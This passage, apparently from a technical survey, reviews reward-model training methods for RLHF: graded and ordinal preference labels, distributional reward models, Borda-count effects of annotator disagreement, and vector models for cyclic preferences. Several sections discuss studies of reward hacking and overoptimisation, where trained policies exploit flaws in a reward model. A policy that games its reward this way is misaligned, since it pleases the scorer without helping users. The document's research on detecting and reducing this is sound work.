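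Meta soon removed the margin because of "diminishing improvements after data scaling", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The developers also filtered out pairs with similar answers. We would expect diminishing returns if strength labels mainly reduce the amount of data needed.

The soft-label loss turns each level into a probability $p$ that the chosen answer is really the better one:

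$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}=-p\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)-(1-p)\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_l)-r(x,y_w)\big).$$

A developer might set $p$ to 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the four levels. The loss is lowest when the predicted preference probability equals $p$, which happens at a reward gap of 2.94 for the strongest level and 0.62 for the weakest. The plain and margin losses always decrease as the gap widens.

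Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that these losses, and the scaled loss from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, are not based on a model of how people choose a label. Developers set the margins, weights or probabilities by intuition and have to set them again whenever the scale changes. For example, if two answers have equal scores and the margin is 3, the margin loss gives each a 4.7% chance of winning, so the two chances add up to less than 10% instead of 100%.

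### Learning the thresholds from data

Afsharrad and colleagues replace these losses with ordinal regression, a long-established statistical method for ordered categories. Let $s=r(x,A)-r(x,B)$ be the score difference. We can picture an annotator who perceives $s$ plus a random error with a logistic distribution, and who picks a label according to where the result falls on a line divided by thresholds. With five labels, numbered from 1 for "B much better" to 5 for "A much better", there are four thresholds $\zeta_1<\zeta_2<\zeta_3<\zeta_4$. The annotator picks label $k$ or lower when the perceived difference is below $\zeta_k$, so

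$$P(\text{label}\le k)=\sigma(\zeta_k-s), \qquad P(\text{label}=k)=\sigma(\zeta_k-s)-\sigma(\zeta_{k-1}-s),$$

where $\zeta_0=-\infty$ and $\zeta_5=+\infty$. For a score difference of 1 and thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, the probabilities are as follows (they add up to 1 before rounding):

| Label | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | $1-\sigma(1)$ | 0.27 |
| A slightly better | $\sigma(1)-\sigma(-0.5)$ | 0.35 |
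| Tie | $\sigma(-0.5)-\sigma(-1.5)$ | 0.20 |
| B slightly better | $\sigma(-1.5)-\sigma(-3)$ | 0.14 |
| B much better | $\sigma(-3)$ | 0.05 |

Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model's weights together to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded label. With two labels and a single threshold at zero, this quantity is the Bradley-Terry loss.

The probability of "A much better" simplifies to $\sigma(s-2)$, so for this label the new loss is exactly a margin loss, with a margin of 2 that comes from the data. "A slightly better" is most probable at $s=1.25$, halfway between its two thresholds, so the new loss narrows the gap between the scores if it is wider than that, whereas the margin loss would keep widening it. For a tie, the new loss pulls the two scores together.

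Which answer is labelled A is arbitrary, so the thresholds should be symmetric around zero unless annotators favour a position. Afsharrad and colleagues tried symmetric and asymmetric thresholds, and the symmetric ones did better in 10 of 12 comparisons. They also prove that if the scores and thresholds sort every training pair correctly, multiplying them all by a constant above 1 lowers the loss, so training never converges. To prevent this, they add a penalty on the squared thresholds. The penalty's weight has to be tuned, and the values they chose by search ranged from 0.1 to 5 depending on the model and dataset.

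### Does ordinal regression predict preferences better?

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose labels have seven levels from −3 to +3. The comparison is fair in that they gave every loss the same strength labels. Averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset, symmetric ordinal regression scored 78.5 on RewardBench, the scaled loss 76.8, the margin loss 75.4 and soft labels 73.8. On RM-Bench, symmetric ordinal regression averaged 63.8, one point above the margin loss.

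The results behind these averages vary widely. On RewardBench, ordinal regression beat the best of the three older losses in only three of the six combinations. It led by 4.1 points with Llama and HelpSteer2 but trailed by 3.9 with Zephyr and the same data. All experiments used a single random seed, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence. The paper's noise tests suggest how much scores can move by chance. The RewardBench score was 84.3 with clean labels, 80.8 when the researchers shifted 75% of the training labels by one level, and 84.6 when they shifted all of them.

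Plain Bradley-Terry is missing from the main tables and appears only in an analysis of errors on RewardBench. There, a Llama model trained with it on HelpSteer2 misordered 433 pairs, compared with 282 for the ordinal model. That would be a large improvement, but the category accuracies reported for the same ordinal setup imply roughly 400 to 500 errors over the whole benchmark. The 282 figure therefore probably comes from a different training run or from a subset of the prompts.

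In the same analysis, among pairs where the worse answer scored higher, the average gap between the two scores fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better calibration. But the penalty on the thresholds also shrinks the scores, whereas the plain loss does not limit their growth over repeated passes through a small dataset. To tell whether the errors became milder, one would have to divide each model's average gap on these pairs by its typical gap.

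The result on predicting preference strength is more convincing. The researchers froze models trained with the older losses, fitted thresholds to their score gaps, and used each model to predict the preference level of 448 unseen HelpSteer2 pairs. The best of these models was within one level 48.7% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the model that had learned scores and thresholds together. So joint training puts more information about preference strength into the scores. The researchers did not test whether a policy benefits from that information.

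### The statistical case for finer labels

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, had already given the soft-label loss the kind of model that Afsharrad and colleagues say it lacks. Liu and colleagues code each label as a number $Z$, with 1 for "A better", 0 for "B better", 0.5 for a tie and values in between for weaker preferences. They assume only that annotators are right on average, meaning that the mean of $Z$ equals the share of the population that prefers A. They suggest writing this into the annotation guidelines, for example by defining "slightly better" as an answer that 75% of people would prefer.

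Suppose 80% of people prefer A. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. A label on a three-level scale can be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which gives the same mean but a variance of 0.06. If the scale has a level at 0.8, the variance can be zero. Because the loss is linear in the label $Z$, its expected value depends only on the mean label. Every scale therefore leads to the same reward model with unlimited data, but the finer scale is less noisy when data is limited.

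Liu and colleagues formalize this in a theorem about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, and therefore how much it may overfit. One can always turn a finer label into a binary one by tossing a suitably weighted coin. The toss adds noise but no information, and averaging out that noise cannot increase the complexity. Any scale that satisfies their assumption is therefore at least as good as binary labels by this measure, though the theorem does not give the size of any improvement.

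The assumption treats strength of preference and agreement among people as the same thing. If two answers differ by one spelling mistake, everyone may call the correct one "slightly better". A soft label of 0.8 then trains the reward model to predict, wrongly, that a fifth of people would choose the answer with the mistake. However, the small reward gap it learns is arguably a better measure of how much the mistake matters than the very wide gap that Bradley-Terry training would learn from unanimous votes. Ordinal regression can accommodate this case if annotators are generally this consistent, because the thresholds can move apart until "slightly better" is nearly certain at a moderate gap.

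To test the effect of finer labels, Liu and colleagues used the roughly 77,000 pairs of a Skywork preference dataset. A 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data supplied a preference probability for each pair, and the researchers derived labels with two, three or five levels from it. They then trained small models from Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B with the same cross-entropy loss, which for binary labels is the standard Bradley-Terry loss. Average accuracy over five runs, in per cent, was:

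| Labels | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8 | 81.9 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Five levels | 93.7 | 81.0 | 93.7 | 85.8 |
| Three levels | 93.6 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 85.8 |
| Binary | 93.3 | 76.7 | 93.7 | 82.4 |

Only the labels differ between rows, so this comparison isolates their effect much better than a comparison of published reward models. Training with five preference levels instead of two raised scores by 4.3 and 3.5 points on RewardBench, the out-of-distribution test, and most of the gain came from adding a tie. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, there was almost no difference. This pattern fits poorly with the theory, which covers new examples from the training distribution but not RewardBench.

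A more likely explanation is distillation, the training of a small model on a larger one's outputs. The 27-billion-parameter model led the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, and finer labels pass on more of what it had learned. Liu and colleagues make this comparison themselves. They also generated the labels to satisfy the assumption about averages, without any human annotators. When they repeated the Llama experiment with a hinge loss, which stops penalising a correctly ordered pair once its two scores are far enough apart, the gain from using five levels fell to 0.8 points.

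### What ties can teach

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. When that share rose from zero to three quarters, accuracy on RewardBench went from 76.6% to 77.5% with Llama and from 83.2% to 82.4% with Gemma. Both differences are within the variation between runs, which suggests that a tie is about as useful for training the reward model as a decided pair, so dropping ties would discard informative data. When all the pairs were ties, accuracy fell below 50%, because a model that gives every answer the same score fits them perfectly.

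An older way to include ties is the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, which puts the chance that A wins at

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+\lambda e^{r(x,B)}}, \qquad \lambda\ge 1,$$

and assigns whatever probability is left over to a tie. Liu and colleagues reject it for reward modelling because a developer has to tune $\lambda$, and because a scale with more levels would need several such parameters. But the winning probability equals $\sigma(s-\log\lambda)$, so this is ordinal regression with three labels and thresholds at $\pm\log\lambda$. Learning the thresholds from data, as Afsharrad and colleagues do, removes most of the objection.

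### When annotators use the scale differently

One annotator may call nearly every preference "much better" while another hardly ever does. Neither ordinal paper tests the effect of such differences. Afsharrad and colleagues report that their method is robust to "systematic shift noise", but they created this noise by moving each affected label up or down one level at random. Such errors largely cancel out, and a shift of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. Replacing labels with random ones did more damage, lowering the RewardBench average from 84.3 to 80.4 when a quarter of the labels were replaced and to 75.7 when half were. They trained no other loss on the noisy labels, so we cannot tell whether noise harms ordinal regression more or less than plain Bradley-Terry.

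Consistent differences between annotators are harder to deal with. If answer A's score is 1 higher than answer B's, an annotator whose top threshold is 1 will call A "much better" half the time, while one whose top threshold is 4 will do so about 5% of the time. If the two label different pairs and the reward model has only one set of thresholds, some of the difference in their labeling habits will show up in the answers' scores. Binary labels avoid this problem because both annotators still prefer A. Separate thresholds for each annotator would be a natural remedy, but estimating them would require enough labels from every person.

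To avoid comparing strengths across annotators, *ResponseRank* (2025) divides the comparisons into groups within which a signal of strength should mean the same thing, such as those made by one annotator, and uses only the order of the signals within each group. The signal can be a stated rating or the time the annotator took to respond. If an annotator rates every preference one level too high, the result does not change as long as the order of the ratings stays the same. An annotator who gives every pair the same rating provides no information about strength, so the reward model can learn only from the binary choice for those pairs.

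## Should a reward model give a distribution instead of one number?

Annotators use rating scales differently, and they also prefer different answers. A scalar reward model cannot represent this disagreement because it outputs a single number, so several research groups have built reward models that output a probability distribution over scores. The distribution can be wide because people disagree about the answer, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Collecting more labels does not remove this spread, and the developer has to decide whose preferences count. The distribution can also be wide because the training data contains too few similar answers to estimate the score precisely, which is called epistemic uncertainty. In that case, the developer can collect more labels to narrow it or keep the policy away from such answers.

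The Bradley-Terry model already implies a distribution of scores for each answer, but with a fixed spread. Suppose a labeller perceives each answer's score plus a random error from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and picks the answer that seems better. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution, so the chance of picking A is exactly $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that this makes Bradley-Terry a special case of a model with random scores. The error has a standard deviation of about 1.28 points for every answer, while the alternatives let the spread differ from answer to answer.

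### What Bradley-Terry training does with disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry training on data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by the share of voters who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all rivals.

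Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If we add up the shares of annotators who prefer each answer to each of the other two, A gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B gets 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and C gets 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. If we fit Bradley-Terry scores to equal numbers of A-B, A-C and B-C comparisons, B scores 1.55, A 1.24 and C 0. B gets the highest score even though 60% of annotators prefer A to B, and the fitted model predicts that only 42% do.

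Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let $z$ be a rival drawn from the pool of answers that annotators compare. At the scores that minimise the expected loss, its derivative with respect to $r(y)$ is zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]=\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y\succ z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. In the example, the model predicts that B gets 58% of the votes against A and 82% against C. Both figures are wrong, but they add up to the correct 1.4. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, so a real reward model only approximates the result.

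B is arguably a reasonable winner, since everyone ranks it first or second while 40% rank A last. Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and critics object that this rewards bland ones. More awkwardly, the winner depends on which other answers are included. Without C, which everyone ranks below B, A would win by 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can also change the winner, which matters because a language model often produces many paraphrases of one answer.

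The winner also changes if a developer replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, as many do to remove noise. A then wins both of its comparisons and comes first under what is known as Copeland's rule, which counts majority victories. Annotators can also affect the result by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters claimed to rank C above B, the Borda scores would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A would win.

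Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to a minority. Preference labels then favour leaving it out, even if including it has the higher average benefit. They prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons alone. The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random error to every answer, so the problem arises when disagreement is concentrated on particular answers.

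Siththaranjan and colleagues show how large the effect can be with a small simulation in which each option is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility is $a$. From 0.8 upwards, it is either $2a$ or zero with equal probability, so the average is still $a$. Borda count ranks the options at 0.9 and 0.4 equally, and the utilities learned by standard training closely followed the Borda count.

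### Giving each answer its own spread

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, comes in two versions. One outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and treats its score as a normally distributed random variable. If an annotator prefers A to B, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 1 between the means, the predicted preference probability is 92% if both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% if both are 2. The categorical version instead gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that a random draw for A exceeds one for B, with ties counting as half.

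The categorical version can fit the three-answer example exactly. Suppose B always scores 2, C always scores 1, and A scores 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. These distributions reproduce all three preference rates, and A's two peaks show that it divides people. A's mean is 1.8, so B still ranks first. But if the scale went up to 10, A could score 10 instead of 3, which would fit the preferences equally well and raise A's mean to 6. Preference data therefore can't determine which answer has the highest mean, though they can determine which has the lowest possible score, because A's low score must be below C's on any scale.

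Both versions draw the two answers' scores independently, which is wrong when one hidden cause affects both scores. Suppose half the population likes two similar answers and half dislikes both, but everyone agrees that the first is slightly better. With independent draws from those two-peaked distributions, the first answer wins only 75% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, where half the labels record which answer was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. The reward model is not given the objective behind each label. The test used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe answer and one harmful one.

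| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

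When answers were scored by the mean of their distribution, both distributional models gave the harmful answer the higher score more often than the standard model did. All the improvement came from using the 1% quantile, the score that an answer falls below only 1% of the time. Using this quantile penalises an answer that scores high on one objective and very low on the other. Helpfulness accuracy was about two points lower than with the standard model.

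Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the distributional models to detect the mixture of objectives, without giving the models any information about it. They measured the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. For the mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. The categorical model gave lower values (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so the measure is useful for comparing datasets under the same model, but its absolute value means little.

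They state plainly that the spread represents hidden context and not a lack of data. Even with unlimited comparisons, it would remain.

### Other ways to learn a distribution

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, estimates the spread from ratings. A frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model supplies the features. For each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, 19 linear layers predict the 5th, 10th, ..., 95th percentiles of the rating. The loss for percentile $\tau$ increases by $\tau$ for each point the prediction is too low and by $1-\tau$ for each point it is too high. At the 5th percentile ($\tau = 0.05$), a prediction one point too high adds 19 times as much loss as one that is one point too low, so the average loss is lowest when 5% of ratings fall below the prediction.

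A second network reads the prompt and assigns a weight to each attribute. Training fits these weights to preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the mean of the combined distribution. The formula averages the attributes' percentiles, so the result is not a true mixture, although Dorka calls it one. If an answer is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, equal weights put every percentile at 0.5, whereas a true mixture would have peaks at 0 and 1. The combined distribution therefore loses the conflict between attributes and keeps only the spread of ratings within each one. Dorka intends this spread to represent only disagreement, but it must also include any variation that the frozen features fail to explain.

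*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a model that needs no new output layer and, despite the name, trains only on ordinary preference pairs, not the graded labels of ordinal regression. It takes the language model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the next token and rescales them to add up to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen answer's rating exceeds the rejected one's, and the reward is the mean rating. The loss pushes chosen answers towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1, so a distribution stays wide only where similar answers have conflicting labels or the model cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones. The paper interprets a wide distribution as both disagreement and low confidence, but the loss does not separate the two.

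*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) adds a distribution to a scalar reward model that has already been trained. A small extra network takes the answer's embedding $e$ and a possible score $r$ and outputs a number $f(e,r)$, with the probability of that score proportional to $e^{f(e,r)}$. The network learns to distinguish the scalar model's own score, with a little random noise added, from 768 decoy scores drawn around the original. To score a new answer, the method starts from the scalar model's score and adjusts it to increase $f$ for up to 50 steps, searching for the most likely score. If the original score is outside the range −2 to 2, the search starts from a random point within that range.

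This spread seems unlikely to measure disagreement. The method uses the preference labels only to filter out the roughly 25% of pairs that the scalar model ranks wrongly. The scalar model's score is a fixed linear function of the embedding, so the score has no variation to learn once the embedding is known. A perfect fit would reproduce the injected noise, with a variance of about 1.2 for every answer. Lochab and Zhang measured average variances from 1.2 on one set of difficult chat questions to 3.1 on an easier set. They attribute the difference to ambiguity in the task, but imperfect fit could explain it equally well.

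The only design here with separate terms for disagreement and lack of data comes from Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. The reward is a sum of factors that cannot be negative:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k.$$

The network outputs a distribution for each $\theta_k$, the strength of factor $k$ in this answer, to represent ambiguity in the preference. The weights $\Phi_k$ are shared by all answers, and their distribution represents uncertainty about what makes an answer good. Training maximises the expected Bradley-Terry log-likelihood minus a penalty that keeps both distributions close to priors favouring values near zero. Among the model's weights, only the $\Phi_k$ have distributions, since the underlying language model has ordinary fixed weights. PPO still takes one number per answer, so the reward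 distribution can affect the policy only through the summary the developer passes to PPO.

Apart from the energy-based model, these methods either fix the shape of the distribution or divide it into a few levels. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, argue that a normal distribution cannot have two peaks, that a categorical one is only as fine as its bins, and that separately predicted quantiles can come out in the wrong order. They instead use diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. A small network takes the frozen language model's embedding and a random number, and removes noise from the number step by step to produce a possible reward. Each new random number gives another sample from the distribution. Training adds noise to known ratings and penalises the squared error in the network's estimate of that noise. The default reward is the average over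 samples and attributes.

Preference pairs contain no ratings, so Wang and colleagues give the winner a fixed reward of +0.5 and the loser −0.5, and add a Bradley-Terry loss on the denoised values. With the fixed rewards alone, the predicted distribution for an answer that wins half its comparisons would have two peaks. This would happen even when all annotators agreed, if half the answers it was compared with were better and half were worse. Two peaks are therefore better evidence of annotator disagreement if the model was trained on ratings instead of preference pairs.

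### Does the distribution improve accuracy?

Each comparison below is between reward models built on the same or similar base models. The scalar baseline for quantile regression is ArmoRM, which predicts one value per attribute and is trained on much the same data. The role-play figure combines pairwise accuracy with tests of picking good and bad answers from a set.

| Distributional model | Test | Scalar baseline | Distributional |
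|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression, Llama-3 8B | RewardBench | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Energy-based, 44M | RewardBench | 55.1 | 56.2 |
| Energy-based, 8B | RewardBench | 93.1 | 93.4 |
| Ordinal ratings, Qwen2.5 7B | Role-play | 63.5 | 64.3 |
| Bayesian factors, Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | RewardBench | 64.5 | 72.5 |
| Bayesian factors, Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 pairs | RewardBench | 77.5 | 79.5 |
| Bayesian factors, 8B | RewardBench | 93.1 | 93.6 |

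For the 8-billion-parameter models, every gain is about the size of the sampling error or smaller. The comparison in the last row also favors the Bayesian model, because Duan and colleagues made it by further training a finished Skywork reward model. Dorka's model scored 7.6 points above the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its features, but it was trained on many more ratings and preference pairs, so ArmoRM is the fairer comparison.

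The evidence for the ordinal model is somewhat better. Replacing its loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same Qwen 32B model lowered scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. The headline improvement of 2.9 to 7.4% comes from comparisons with other groups' reward models. On the role-play test, a Bradley-Terry model with a margin scored 64.2 and the ordinal model scored 64.3.

None of these benchmarks uses the spread, because each model reduces the distribution to its mean, its peak or another single score before the comparison. The distribution can therefore improve accuracy only by changing what the model learns. Conflicting labels might, for instance, widen an answer's distribution instead of pulling its mean back and forth, which is roughly Dorka's explanation for the small gain over ArmoRM. For the diffusion model, the average of many samples estimates the same quantity that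 ordinary regression on the ratings would predict directly. The extra samples remove noise that the sampling introduced, though Wang and colleagues present them as a new way to use computing time to get a better score. They report that their model matches or surpasses ArmoRM and quantile regression with the same data and frozen features.

The large gains for the Bayesian model look more like the effect of regularisation, meaning constraints that keep a model from fitting accidental patterns, than of modelling uncertainty. The gains are largest when training data are scarce or mislabelled, which is when such constraints help most. Trained on 1,000 examples, the Bayesian model matched a Bradley-Terry model trained on 20,000 on RewardBench, and its advantage grew as Duan and colleagues corrupted more of the labels. It also relied less on length: on difficult pairs in which the worse answer was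 longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123. InfoRM, a rival method that limits how much information about the answer reaches the score, reached 71.2 in the 40,000-pair setting and beat the Bayesian model by 80.7 to 79.5 in the 400,000-pair one. Because the Bayesian model adds sparse factors and uncertainty together, we can't tell from its lead over the scalar baseline which of the two helped.

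### Does it delay overoptimisation?

A spread that represents disagreement between annotators is poorly suited to detecting overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues attributed most overoptimisation to extrapolation, which happens when a policy finds answers unlike those in the training data. Annotators have never seen these answers, so they have expressed no disagreement about them. To flag them, the reward model would have to represent uncertainty due to a lack of data, which Dorka explicitly leaves out, as do Siththaranjan and colleagues.

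Even so, Lochab and Zhang found some protection. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy for 3,000 PPO steps and judged it with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. With the energy-based reward, the gold score peaked higher and fell later than with the scalar model or with ensembles of three scalar models, though the advantage narrowed under a strong KL penalty. The refinement can correct very inflated scores. In one example, it lowered the score from 10.59 to 0.49 for a speech arguing that one gender is superior, but only from 7.10 to 6.46 for a refusal. For scores this high, however, the search starts at a random point between −2 and 2, so some of the protection may come from the restart rather than the learned distribution.

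Duan and colleagues report that the gold score in best-of-N sampling stayed consistent with their model's reward as the distance from the starting policy grew, while a Bradley-Terry model showed reward hacking. Their PPO results are weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over two starting policies on eight benchmarks, but the averages printed for the starting policies do not match the individual scores. The gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points when recomputed from those scores. Nearly all of the 7.5-point gain comes from a reading test and a trivia test, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. Preference training is unlikely to have taught the model that many new facts, so a change in how it formats answers is a more plausible cause.

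They also compared the trained policy with its starting model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers 50% of the time and the starting model's 22%, and the rest were ties. On 50 of the pairs, two human experts preferred the trained policy 51% of the time on average and the starting model 31%. Training helped, but a scalar reward model might have helped just as much.

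### Putting the spread to use

A policy can take the spread of possible rewards into account only if its training reward includes it. Dorka includes it by using the utility $\mathbb{E}[-e^{-\lambda r}]$, which weights low rewards more heavily. At $\lambda=2$, an answer equally likely to earn a reward of 0 or 1 has a mean reward of 0.5 but the same utility as an answer certain to earn 0.28. Dorka trained one policy on this utility and another on the mean reward. The risk-averse policy had higher predicted scores at the 5th to 25th percentiles, and the two had similar mean rewards. But Dorka scored the policies with the same reward model used to train them, so the experiment shows that the risk-averse policy learned its objective, not that people would find fewer of its answers bad.

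When developers choose how much weight to give the low end of the distribution, they are partly deciding whose objections count. Using the 1% quantile can let a very small group veto an answer. A developer may want this when the group objects that the answer helps someone build a weapon, but much less so when a few people dislike its politics. The width of the distribution doesn't distinguish these cases.

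Developers can also use the spread to decide when not to rely on the score. Wang and colleagues checked their diffusion model against repeated human annotations and found that its distributions had more distinct peaks where people disagreed more. This is more direct evidence than a benchmark score that the spread reflects disagreement. They report better decisions when the model abstains on uncertain cases, and also when it scores answers by a lower confidence bound, which subtracts an allowance for the spread from the mean. They also report that using the diffusion model as the reward improved the trained policy. A scalar model can abstain too, when two scores are close. A distribution is worth the added complexity only if it helps identify mistakes that this simple rule misses, such as those on pairs where the means are far apart but there is a lot of disagreement about one of the answers.

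## Can a single score represent preferences that run in a circle?

Suppose labellers prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by 70% to 30%. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 70% preference means a score gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.847$. A would have to score 0.847 more than B, B 0.847 more than C, and C 0.847 more than A. No three scores can do this, because the gaps around a circle add up to zero. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is $-\ln 0.5=0.693$, while a model that predicted the 70% preferences correctly would have a loss of $-0.7\ln 0.7-0.3\ln 0.3=0.611$.

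Preferences that run in a circle are called intransitive, or cyclic, and they can arise even when every annotator is consistent. If one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single score can fit these pooled votes, although a separate score for each annotator would fit that annotator's ranking perfectly.

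A scalar model can still order two of the three pairs in such a cycle correctly. The ranking A, B, C matches the majority preference for A over B and B over C, but not for C over A. Pairwise accuracy can therefore reach 67%, even though the predicted probabilities are poor.

### Reading both answers together

A pairwise preference model reads the prompt and both answers as one input and outputs the probability that the first answer is better. It never scores an answer by itself, so its predictions for the three pairs don't have to fit any ranking. (Language models that compare two answers in words, which a later section covers, work on the same principle.)

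The drawback is that comparing every answer with every other takes $K(K-1)/2$ runs of the network for $K$ answers. That is 10 runs for 5 answers but 124,750 for 500, where a scalar model needs 500. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, add that the order of the two answers affects the prediction, because a language model has access to the first answer when it processes the second, but not the reverse. Shuffling the order during training only reduces this effect. Averaging the predictions for both orders removes it but doubles the number of runs.

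### A vector for each answer

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues can represent cycles at roughly the cost of a scalar model. The network reads each answer once and outputs a short vector instead of a single number. In the simplest version, A gets the vector $(a_1,a_2)$, B gets $(b_1,b_2)$, and

$$s(A\succ B)=a_1b_2-a_2b_1, \qquad P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(s(A\succ B)\big).$$

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of $s$, a property called skew-symmetry, so the probabilities for the two orders add up to 1. The product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied by the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A's vector to B's. If the vectors for A, B and C have length 1 and point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the angles from A to B, from B to C and from C to A are all 120 degrees. Each product is then $\sin 120°=0.866$, and each preference probability is $\sigma(0.866)=0.70$,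 which reproduces the cycle we started with.

If the second number is 1 for every answer, the product becomes $a_1-b_1$ and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Longer vectors consist of several such pairs. The model adds up their products, and an extra layer sets each pair's weight based on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of $2k$ numbers can reproduce any set of pairwise scores among $k$ answers. Their experiments used vectors of two to eight numbers.

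The vectors can also represent preferences that have a clear order but don't add up as Bradley-Terry requires. If the vectors for A, B and C are at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a probability of 0.70. Bradley-Terry would predict 0.85 for the third probability from the first two. A vector model might therefore fit real preferences better than Bradley-Terry even if none of them were cyclic.

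To test the model on cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers with AI-generated ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. They looked for sets of answers in which A beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and so on back to A. The vector model was 100% accurate on all four datasets. The Bradley-Terry model scored between 61.6% and 62.9% on three of them and 50.0% on the other. Those three scores are close to 67%, the most any scalar model can achieve on cycles of three, though Zhang and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry results as random guessing.

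The datasets had only 216 to 363 instances each, training ran for 50 passes, and the accuracy figures come from the training dataset, although Zhang and colleagues say they used different comparison pairs. The result therefore shows that the model can represent cycles, but it is little evidence about whether the model would predict them among new answers. The cycles also exist only because the criterion changes from one pair to the next, and neither model receives the criterion as an input.

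When both models were trained on about 80,000 Skywork preference pairs starting from Gemma 2B, the vector model scored 82.3 on RewardBench and Bradley-Terry scored 74.9. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B, they scored 91.9 and 90.6. The vector model's scores are its best across four vector lengths. Cycles can't explain the gain, because each RewardBench prompt comes with only one pair of answers.

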